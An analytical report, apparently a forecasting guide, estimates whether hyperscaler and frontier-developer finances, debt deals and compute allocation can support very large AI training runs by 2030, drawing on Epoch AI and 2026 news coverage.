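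Epoch AI fitted trends to the quarterly filings of the five hyperscalers from the release of GPT-4 to early 2026. Their capex grew 70% a year and their operating cash flow 23%, so capex was on course to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The projected date ranges from the second to the fourth quarter, depending on where the trend starts. At the end of October, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the crossover had happened.

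The next table compares four companies' results, as reported by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, with the dates that Epoch AI's trends implied. Oracle, the fifth company, had crossed over earlier.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Crossover date on Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | About mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 |
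| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |
| Total | −$26.1 billion | |

Alphabet and Meta went negative well ahead of their trends, but single quarters are noisy. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and put $3.2 billion into inventory, including AI chips it plans to sell. Without those two items, it would have been only $0.7 billion short. Microsoft's surplus was larger than it would otherwise have been because late deliveries postponed some of its spending.

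Free cash flow is steadier when totaled over twelve months. The four companies' combined total was $62.4 billion in the year to September, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. The main cause is higher capital spending rather than weak business. The Next Web reports that Amazon's free cash flow for the year to March fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion even though its operating cash flow rose 30%.

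### How large the gap could become

The two trends can be extended to 2030. Suppose that capex and operating cash flow both come to $777 billion in 2026, the total that Vanguard gives for capex. If both keep growing at the rates Epoch AI measured, the five companies need the following:

| Year | Operating cash flow | Capex | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
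| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.4 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $2.4 trillion |
| 2030 | $1.8 trillion | $6.5 trillion | $4.7 trillion |

The outside money needed adds up to about $8.5 trillion over four years. According to Tunguz, hyperscalers sold an average of $20 billion in bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and $96 billion in 2025. He expected $159 billion in 2026 and cites a Morgan Stanley projection of $1.5 trillion over the next few years. Borrowing that much would cover the gap until about the end of 2028. After that, 70% growth would require either far more debt than projected or a large jump in the companies' earnings.

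If capex follows the consensus path, reaching $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying almost flat, the companies would need about $150 billion in outside financing in 2027 and could cover their own spending again in 2028. By 2030 they would have a surplus of nearly $600 billion a year. This is a little more optimistic than S&P Global's forecast, as reported by Yicai, which has negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and a recovery by 2029 for a group that also includes SpaceX. Even the consensus path provides more than twenty times the chips that the target run needs, so the financing test matters more for the growth trend than for the target.

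Forecasts of the gap have tended to grow. In July, analysts raised their estimates of hyperscalers' operating cash flow but raised their capex estimates by more, according to Apollo (2026), an investment firm that lends to AI projects. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September an analyst at Arete Research expected the four largest companies to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses would generate. That spending estimate already looks low, because Fitzgerald's figures for the same companies come to more than $1.7 trillion by the end of 2027.

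The 23% growth rate for operating cash is the weakest number in the table, because Epoch AI did not model how the new data centres will affect cash flow. Operating cash will grow faster if the data centres earn well, but it could grow more slowly if AI takes business from older products such as web search.

Large companies have several ways to fill a funding gap before they have to cut spending. In the third quarter Alphabet bought back no shares, borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new stock. It had earlier raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) reports that Meta has launched a $35 billion share sale and plans a further $60 billion programme.

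### Promises that don't yet count as spending

Capex records what a company has already bought. A purchase commitment, which is a contract to buy something later, becomes capex only when the supplier delivers. A data centre lease enters the accounts only when the landlord hands over the building. Both can be much larger than a year's capex, and companies disclose them in the notes to their filings. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, gives Alphabet's at the end of September:

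| Obligation | Amount | When Alphabet pays |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | $924.4 billion | As suppliers deliver, over several years |
| Data centre and energy leases not yet started | $130.5 billion | As rent, after handover |
| Backstops and guarantees | $98.5 billion | Only if another company fails to pay |

A forecaster shouldn't add the three together, because the backstop figure is a maximum loss that Alphabet may never bear. The backstops are also growing fastest. They stood at about $51 billion in July, according to Fortune (2026), so they nearly doubled in three months. The purchase commitments alone equal about five years of Alphabet's current operating cash flow, though some are for electricity and video rights rather than chips.

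AI developers have made even larger commitments relative to their size. Anthropic published its finances in October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, and Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts all of its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year. At that rate, the $441 billion equals more than six years of revenue. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

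Anthropic's spending commitments are also revenue its suppliers expect to earn. Microsoft reports $677 billion of contracted future revenue, up 73% in a year, and Alphabet reports $567.7 billion. Part of that money has to come from AI developers that don't yet earn enough to pay it, so these backlogs are weaker evidence of secure demand than investors often assume. Treating a cloud company's backlog and a developer's commitments as separate signs of demand would count the same contract twice.

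Commitments make spending in 2027 and 2028 more certain, because a company that cancels still has to pay. They also make a fall in AI revenue more dangerous, because the company would owe the same amount with less income to cover it.

### The Anthropic case, step by step

In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. By August 2026 lenders had committed almost all of the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the financing was arranged.

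The larger part paid for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, which Broadcom supplies. Anthropic first agreed to lease the systems for five years. A special purpose vehicle, a company created to hold one set of assets and the debt that paid for them, then borrowed $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that Apollo manages. The vehicle buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loans. Investors release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never much exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it.

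Investors chose between three classes of debt, called tranches, with different levels of protection:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Repaid in a default | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it covers any remaining shortfall for the A1 and A2 investors, up to a reported $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted while the vehicle owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $15 billion, the A1 and A2 investors would receive that $15 billion plus another $15 billion from Broadcom, and the B investors would lose everything.

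Broadcom's promise lowers the interest bill without Broadcom lending anything. The B tranche pays 2.75 percentage points more than A2, which on $24 billion would come to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats the difference as an upper bound on the promise's value, because A2 investors also get paid first.

If the average interest rate is 6%, Anthropic would pay about $8.2 billion a year to repay the debt in five equal yearly payments. That amount was nearly all of its annualised revenue when it announced the project, but only 12% of its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

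Project companies at five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The loans come to $10.6 billion per gigawatt, about three-quarters of Epoch AI's $14 billion estimate for the cost of everything except computing hardware.

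At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, the developer TeraWulf must finish the buildings before Fluidstack starts paying under a ten-year lease. Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return for its support. Despite that support, the debt there pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche. Google's promise takes effect only once the lease begins, so lenders also bear the risk of late construction, and the late openings in 2026 suggest that this risk is real.

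### How far the case can be stretched

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. The timing supports this, because investors arranged much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly, and so were lending against expected growth. Some also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the deal as the first on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and others through 2028.

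That plan may exceed what this method can finance. Twenty deals of this size would need about $690 billion of debt and, on the same terms, almost $600 billion of guarantees from Broadcom. Lenders value a guarantee only while they believe the guarantor could pay it. A slump that bankrupted Broadcom's customers would also hurt its own sales, so it might have to pay out when it could least afford to. The platform therefore depends on later lenders accepting less protection, which they may do if the first loans perform well, though none of the debt has yet gone through a downturn.

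The borrower, Anthropic, was also unusual. Its annualised revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, to over $47 billion, according to Epoch AI, and almost any loan to a company growing that fast would look wise. OpenAI, by contrast, ended November with $50 billion of annualised revenue, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. It lost $13.5 billion from operations in the latest quarter and struggled to close a $20 billion funding round even after lowering the target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, links the stalled revenue to OpenAI's newest model.

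Money is evidently available to some developers and not others, and it can move between them within months. If OpenAI had to give up capacity, a rival with cash could rent it and keep the chips running. Financing problems would slow frontier scaling mainly if lenders lost confidence in all the developers at once.

### How much revenue would pay for a trillion dollars

In the end, customers have to repay the investment. The revenue needed depends on how long the equipment lasts, the interest rate, and the share of revenue left to pay for equipment after other costs. For a sum borrowed at interest rate r and repaid in equal amounts over n years:

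yearly payment = sum × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

If $1 trillion of AI capex follows the split in Epoch AI's estimate for a gigawatt of servers, 68% goes to computing hardware and 32% to buildings and other equipment that last 15 years. If the hardware lasts five years and financing costs 8% a year, the annual payments are $170 billion for the hardware and $37 billion for the rest, or about $208 billion in total.

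A cloud company has a larger share of its revenue available to pay for this than a developer does. Amazon's cloud business kept 39% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit after depreciation, so 60% before depreciation is a reasonable guess. Anthropic, a developer, spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion second-quarter revenue on compute, or 48%. If a sixth of that spending went on electricity and the landlord's other running costs, 40% of revenue was left for the equipment.

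| Hardware life and interest rate | Yearly payments | Revenue needed at 60% | Revenue needed at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years, 8% | $208 billion | $350 billion | $520 billion |
| 6 years, 8% | $185 billion | $310 billion | $460 billion |
| 3 years, 8% | $301 billion | $500 billion | $750 billion |
| 5 years, 6% | $194 billion | $320 billion | $490 billion |
| 5 years, 12% | $236 billion | $390 billion | $590 billion |
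| 3 years, 12% | $330 billion | $550 billion | $830 billion |

Hardware life matters more than the interest rate. Shortening it from five years to three costs as much as raising the rate from 8% to nearly 21%.

Anthropic and OpenAI together now bring in about $117 billion a year. On the first row, their revenue would have to grow 4.4-fold to pay for $1 trillion of equipment, or 45% a year until the end of 2030, which appears well below their recent growth. But the hyperscalers expect to spend about $1 trillion every year, and on the consensus path they would spend about $5.4 trillion from 2026 to 2030. If 80% of that is for AI, the yearly payments reach about $900 billion by 2030. Covering them would take $1.5 trillion of revenue if 60% of revenue goes to the payments, or $2.2 trillion if 40% does.

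If developers had to earn the whole $2.2 trillion, the two companies' revenue would have to double every year for four years. Anthropic's grew more than sevenfold in 2026, and OpenAI's has doubled since February, but neither has had to sustain such growth from a base of $100 billion. Investors seem to expect less revenue than that. PitchBook (2026) calculated that a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. If OpenAI matched that, the two would earn $690–900 billion. Anthropic has since listed at about $1.5 trillion, which implies that investors now expect more, though probably not enough to reach $2.2 trillion.

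Comparing the total with two companies' revenue is too harsh a test, however, because much of the equipment serves other customers. Meta uses its chips to improve advertising, Google also uses its own to run search, and cloud companies rent capacity to thousands of businesses.

Amazon is a fairer test at 60%. Its cloud revenue is running at $184 billion a year, and Amazon says that revenue can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40% growth would add about $177 billion a year, enough to pay for roughly $500 billion of equipment. If Amazon's total capex rises to $300 billion in each of those years and the cloud business keeps its 65% share, the cloud business will have spent about $530 billion from 2026 to 2028. Amazon's plan roughly breaks even if it meets its growth target and the servers last five years.

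### The bubble argument

People who expect financing to limit the spending point to three weaknesses. The first is that chips may stop earning money sooner than companies assume. A company that spends $680 billion on hardware and writes it off over six years, as Google does, would record about $113 billion of that cost each year. If the hardware earns nothing after three years, the company will have understated its costs by another $113 billion in each of the first three years. Each new generation of chips makes this more likely, because customers will rent an old chip only at a price that competes with a faster one.

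Cloud executives reply that old chips still make money. In a sponsored article in The Information, CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said that Nvidia's A100, and even the older V100, still bring strong returns. CoreWeave has an interest in saying this because it borrows against its chips, but the rise in H100 rents during 2026 supports the claim. However, the evidence comes from a period of shortage. If supply caught up with demand, old chips would lose value first, and lenders would see the collateral for many loans weaken at the same time.

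The second weakness is that suppliers are funding their own customers. Anthropic's May funding round included $15 billion from hyperscalers, and the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix also invested, according to GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Amazon has committed to invest $25 billion in Anthropic, one of its largest cloud customers, according to InterCapital. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other equipment makers lent telephone start-ups money to buy their equipment, and took heavy losses when the start-ups failed. The comparison has limits, because Anthropic generated $3.9 billion of cash from operations in the first half of 2026, while many of the start-ups never came close to covering their costs.

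The third thing to check is debt. In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that AI companies' valuations looked stretched. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, thought at the time that a crash would mostly hurt shareholders, because debt was funding little of the boom. That argument is weaker now that hyperscalers sell more than $150 billion of bonds a year and special purpose vehicles borrow tens of billions more. A lender that loses money stops lending to other projects, so a default at one developer can raise costs for all of them.

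The argument that the spending can be financed rests on demand. Chittum reports that Amazon has sold most of its 2027 cloud capacity and that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google in the year to the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by the company's standards. Anthropic's stock market listing in November then raised $81 billion, the largest ever. Together with the $122 billion it already had, that would cover almost half of its non-cancellable contracts without any further revenue.

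This is good evidence for the next year or two, but demand can exceed supply at today's prices and still fail to produce the revenue needed for 2030. Some of today's demand also comes from developers spending investors' money. The listing shows that shareholders will still fund the leading developer, but as of December 2026 that is not true of every developer.

### A fall in share prices and a cut in orders

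By the summer, investors had begun to sell shares in companies that were spending heavily. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 7% in July after its first quarter of negative free cash flow. On 29 October they fell almost 13%, the worst day in the company's history, and it lost $500 billion of market value. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its results the same day, and Meta's had fallen a week earlier when its own cash flow turned negative (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Microsoft, the only one of the four with spare cash, rose about 4%. The selling then spread, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November.

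AI spending wasn't the only reason the shares fell. Alphabet's search revenue grew 12% when analysts expected 15%, and Amazon's advertising sales also disappointed. These weak results may matter more for financing AI than the share prices do, because the older businesses supply the cash.

A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling new shares, but doesn't affect the money it has already raised. After a 13% fall, a company has to issue 15% more shares to raise the same amount. This hardly matters for Alphabet, since the $12.4 billion it raised in the third quarter is about 0.4% of its value even after the fall. A loss-making developer or a small cloud company that must raise money every few months is far more exposed, and may have to accept worse terms or stop ordering.

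Managers may also cut spending because shareholders demand it, even when they could afford to continue. The first signs would appear in budgets and orders:

| Signal | What a cut would look like | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Company budgets | Lower guidance that late deliveries don't explain | $720–740 billion for four companies in 2026, with increases planned for 2027 |
| Purchase commitments | Falling totals or cancellation charges | Alphabet's rose from July to October |
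| Chip orders | Shorter queues at TSMC and the memory makers | TSMC still expected tighter supply in 2027 |
| New finance | Failed sales of debt or shares, even by strong borrowers | Anthropic raised $81 billion, while OpenAI struggled to raise $20 billion |

By early December, only the signal in the last row showed any strain, and only for one large borrower. A forecaster should lower a capacity estimate if two or more of these signals worsen at the same time, but not just because share prices fell.

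A cut in spending would take time to affect frontier training. Companies have already paid for much of the capacity due in 2027, and data centres under construction usually get finished because the remaining cost is smaller than the value of the completed site. If financing became unavailable in late 2027, most sites due in 2028 would still open, perhaps with fewer chips. Projects that hadn't started construction would be at risk, and a developer would need those sites for a training run in 2030.

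## How to estimate the share of compute that reaches frontier training

Most of the world's AI chips don't train frontier models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements, cloud companies rent theirs to thousands of smaller businesses, and the frontier developers need a large part of their own to serve customers. To get from the world total to a single training run, a forecaster has to estimate three fractions:

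compute for one run = world compute × developer's share × research's share × final run's share of research

### How much the leading developers use

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. OpenAI was the easiest to measure because it had disclosed the capacity of its rented data centres, 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI rented Nvidia's chips in roughly the mix that Nvidia was selling, which gave 1.7 million H100-equivalents. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16 billion by plausible hourly rents and got a similar number.

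The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running. If chips went into use one quarter after they were sold, 16 million would have been running, or 12 million if the lag was two quarters.

In September, Epoch AI published firmer estimates for five developers. It lists xAI under its new name, SpaceXAI, because SpaceX has bought the company.

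| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip purchases and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip purchases and a guess at the lab's share |
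| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about the Colossus sites |

The five add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably running.

The Anthropic figure rests on a rival's claim that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's cloud bill that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less because it rents many chips designed by Amazon and Google.

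For Google and Meta, the difficulty is dividing a known fleet. Part of the half that Google gives to its cloud business runs DeepMind's Gemini models for corporate customers, and part of the other half runs advertising, search and maps. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

(0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

Applying that to about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation gives DeepMind's 1.6 million. The first guess could range from 20% to 60% and the second from 40% to 80%. Alphabet's accounts provide a weak check. In 2025 the company spent $16.8 billion on a budget line that mainly covers shared AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion of research expenses. Meta's share is harder to estimate because the company said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending would go to its core business, then later that year promised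 its new AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI's estimate of the lab's share of Meta's fleet ranges from a third to four-fifths.

Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold a year at OpenAI, the two largest independent developers.

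Computing capacity can grow faster or slower than spending, depending on the price of compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5 billion, about half of Anthropic's third-quarter bill, went on short-term compute, which usually costs more per hour. If Anthropic paid 30% more for each unit of computing than a year earlier, fourfold spending would buy 3.1 times as much. If better chips made each dollar go 30% further, it would buy 5.2 times as much. The same assumptions give OpenAI growth of 2.3 to 3.9 times. Fourfold growth in capacity is therefore a fair assumption for Anthropic but a high one for OpenAI.

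### How long the share can keep rising

A developer that grows faster than the world takes a larger share each year:

share after t years = starting share × (developer's growth ÷ world growth)^t

Epoch AI's illustration assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, and that their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their combined share then grows by a third each year, reaching 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five.

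World growth of 3 times a year now looks too high, since the current growth in chip sales would multiply the total sold by about 2.6 in 2026. With world growth of 2.5 times, the leaders' share rises by 60% a year and the room runs out much sooner. Counting from the end of 2025:

| Leaders' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Leaders reach 40% | Leaders reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | mid-2028 | late 2030 |
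| 4× | 2.5× | mid-2027 | late 2028 |
| 3× | 2.5× | late 2029 | 2033 |

A ceiling of 80% is generous for two companies, because it would leave Google, Meta, every Chinese developer and all other users of AI with a fifth of the world's chips. If the ceiling is 50%, the leaders on the middle row reach it around the end of 2027. The five developers together have even less room to increase their share, because they started at 38%. If all of them grew fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.5 times, they would need every AI chip in the world by early 2028.

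Epoch AI notes that long contracts may slow the transfer before any ceiling applies, because other customers have already reserved much of the remaining capacity. A developer can still buy out a current user, but in 2026 the seller was often another frontier developer. After renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month, or about $11.50 per chip per hour. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, so its willingness to pay that much is strong evidence of a shortage. Neither deal increased the five developers' combined share, because both moved compute from one frontier developer to another.

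Once the share stops rising, a developer's compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Over three years, growth of 4 times a year multiplies a fleet by 64, while growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by about 16. Sustaining the faster rate would require capital spending to double every year, which is impossible without an economic transformation, according to the financing view. Even without faster growth, developers can train new models on their existing compute and change how they divide it.

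### Final runs, experiments and inference

At the end of 2025, half of OpenAI's compute, roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, went to research. Researchers use this compute for the final training runs of released models, but also to test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data and train models that the company never releases.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of research compute spending that went to final training runs at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the compute needed for each company's released models, priced it at typical hourly rental rates, and compared the result with research compute spending from one quarter earlier, since the spending comes before the release.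 For OpenAI, they used an existing estimate for 2024.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Final runs took less than a quarter of the money at all three companies. Three companies are too few to show whether those behind the frontier spend less on experiments, as they might because they can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's spending fits that pattern, but its figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Z.ai's spending doesn't fit it.

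OpenAI's 2025 fleet, which averaged around 800,000 H100-equivalents, provides a check on these fractions. If half the fleet went to research and a tenth of that half to final training runs, those runs had the equivalent of 40,000 H100s for the year. Running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, these chips would perform 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the largest known training run, Grok 4. A different developer trained Grok 4, so the match shows only that the method gives a plausible order of magnitude.

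The same calculation gives a less comfortable result for 2030. If hyperscalers' spending follows the analysts' consensus, about 350 million H100-equivalents might be running in mid-2030. A developer with 15% of them, slightly more than OpenAI's share in 2025, would have 52 million. The next table assumes that the chips run 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation and that one model gets all the compute the developer sets aside for final training runs that year.

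| Research's share of the developer's compute | Final run's share of research | Size of the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 7×10²⁸ |
| 25% | 10% | 3×10²⁸ |
| 50% | 30% | 2×10²⁹ |
| 25% | 30% | 1×10²⁹ |

If the developer divided its compute as OpenAI recently has, its training run would reach only a third of the 2×10²⁹ FLOP target, even though it owns or rents far more chips than the run needs. To reach the target, it would have to give one model about three times the usual fraction of its research compute. This is physically possible, since a 150-day run would occupy 37% of the fleet and managers could postpone experiments or cut back service to customers. They would do so only if they expected the larger run to produce a much better model than the experiments it displaced.

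Research and inference are also becoming harder to separate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. An agent writing code for an experiment uses chips in the same way as one working for a customer, but its output helps build the next model. Counting all inference as lost to research therefore understates the research effort, though researchers' use of agents still leaves fewer chips for a final training run.

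### How much inference the world's chips can support

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the world could produce if its newest chips were used only to answer requests. The estimate covers all the GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing speed. It assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

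A server answers in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In the second, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, and for every token it has to fetch the model's parameters and its stored record of the conversation from memory. Each stage takes as long as the slower of the two operations:

time = max(calculation time, data-transfer time)

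When a server handles many users together, each fetch of the parameters serves all of them. In the researchers' basic model, with short prompts, the gain stops at about 870 users per rack of 72 chips, where calculation speed becomes the limit. They assumed that the server reads new prompts while it writes earlier answers, and that a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead for the main model to check. They then adjusted the results to match 111 benchmark runs on real hardware, in which chips reached about 65% of their peak calculating speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. They estimated that a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second, so 27,000 racks would produce 10.8 billion. The GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion tokens a second.

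That figure is for short requests, and it falls steeply as prompts get longer:

| Prompt length, for a 1,000-token answer | Typical use | World output per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | General questions | 20 billion tokens |
| 25,000 tokens | Average request from a coding agent | 6 billion tokens |
| 128,000 tokens | Long coding session | 500 million tokens |

For a fixed model and prompt size, capacity grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Memory speed is growing faster, by a factor of 4.1, so computing speed should limit growth in the long run.

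Demand is much harder to measure. Google's token count and an estimate for all providers have both been growing about tenfold a year. Another estimate is extrapolated from heavy users. Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and some Apple engineers may reportedly spend $300 a day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as intensively as these two groups, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

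If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold a year. For long coding sessions, the high estimate of engineers' demand is already eight times supply, and the low estimate would overtake supply in about ten months. For average coding requests, the low estimate would reach supply in about three years.

Epoch AI stresses that the comparison is rough. Token counts mix prompts with answers and small models with large ones, and a line in a search summary takes far less compute to produce than a line of an agent's code. Providers also changed their prices during the period. More efficient models can reduce compute use by replacing expensive ones, or increase it by making new uses affordable. If supply falls short, prices rise or providers set limits until use fits the capacity, so tenfold growth measures the pressure on developers better than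 it predicts their future inference load.

Supply for the most demanding work has also grown faster than the May study projected. According to Epoch AI's November figures, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Tenfold annual growth in demand would therefore outpace supply by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 2.9, so the pressure still increases, but more slowly.

### Rationing in 2026

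Providers limited use during the year for different reasons. Axios reported that by April Anthropic was capping usage at peak hours and some paying customers were hitting limits and outages. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in June Google restricted Meta's use of its Gemini models because demand exceeded its capacity, and that Meta told staff to conserve tokens. This is the clearest case, because Google turned away business from one of the richest companies in the world.

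Limits on free or flat-rate users are weaker evidence, because a provider may not want to subsidise heavy use. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer introduced daily quotas for free users in November, and that those users complained that the company blamed insufficient computing power. Elon Musk gave cost as the reason for slowing down Grok Bot, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’*. Subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan noticed a lower quota after 1 December, according to TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’*.

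There were also signs of spare capacity by the end of November. In *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) describes Anthropic handing back rented chips and SpaceX cutting its rents for Blackwell chips by nearly 30%. He expects more capacity to become available to rent. Anthropic may only have been dropping expensive short-term compute as its long-term capacity arrived. If other large tenants also hand back chips and rents keep falling into 2027, a forecaster should conclude that the shortage has eased.

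### Whether customers crowd out training or pay for it

A chip that is answering a customer can't train a model at the same moment, so growth in demand can take compute from research:

growth in research compute = growth in fleet × (new research share ÷ old research share)

If a fleet's compute quadruples in a year while research's share falls from 50% to 40%, research compute grows 3.2 times. If the share halves over the four years to 2030, the annual growth multiple for research compute is 16% lower than the fleet's, so a fleet growing 2.5 times a year would support research growth of 2.1 times. Research and customer use compete less for chips outside busy hours. Axios reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, which lets research use chips that would otherwise stand idle.

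The opposite reading is that revenue from customers pays for the next data centre. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). In the first half of the year, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion, or 55% of that revenue, on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*). In the third quarter the share rose to almost 60%, and the extra cost helped turn a $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss. Anthropic's growth had also slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue was funding most of the expansion, but Anthropic was adding compute faster than sales.

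OpenAI's research compute grew from 2024 to 2025 even though its share of the total fell. OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $6.8 billion cloud bill on research compute in 2024, or nearly three-quarters, and about half of $16.3 billion in 2025. Customers took a much larger share in 2025, but research spending still rose by 60%. The fleet grew to about 4.5 times its size between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so research computing capacity roughly tripled despite the smaller share.

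That result depended on a fleet that could grow 4.5 times in a year, which required OpenAI to take a larger share of the world's chips. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, extra revenue will mostly push up rents as they bid against each other, and each chip moved to inference will reduce the compute left for training. For 2027, a forecaster can reasonably keep assuming that research uses about half of a leading developer's compute. For 2030, a range of a quarter to a half is safer, with the lower end more likely if the leaders' share of chips has stopped rising by then.

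## How to combine the tests into a forecast for 2030

The tests for chips, power, construction and finance each give a ceiling on the computing capacity that the world can add in a year. A forecaster takes the lowest ceiling for each year:

new capacity = min(chips, power, construction, finance)

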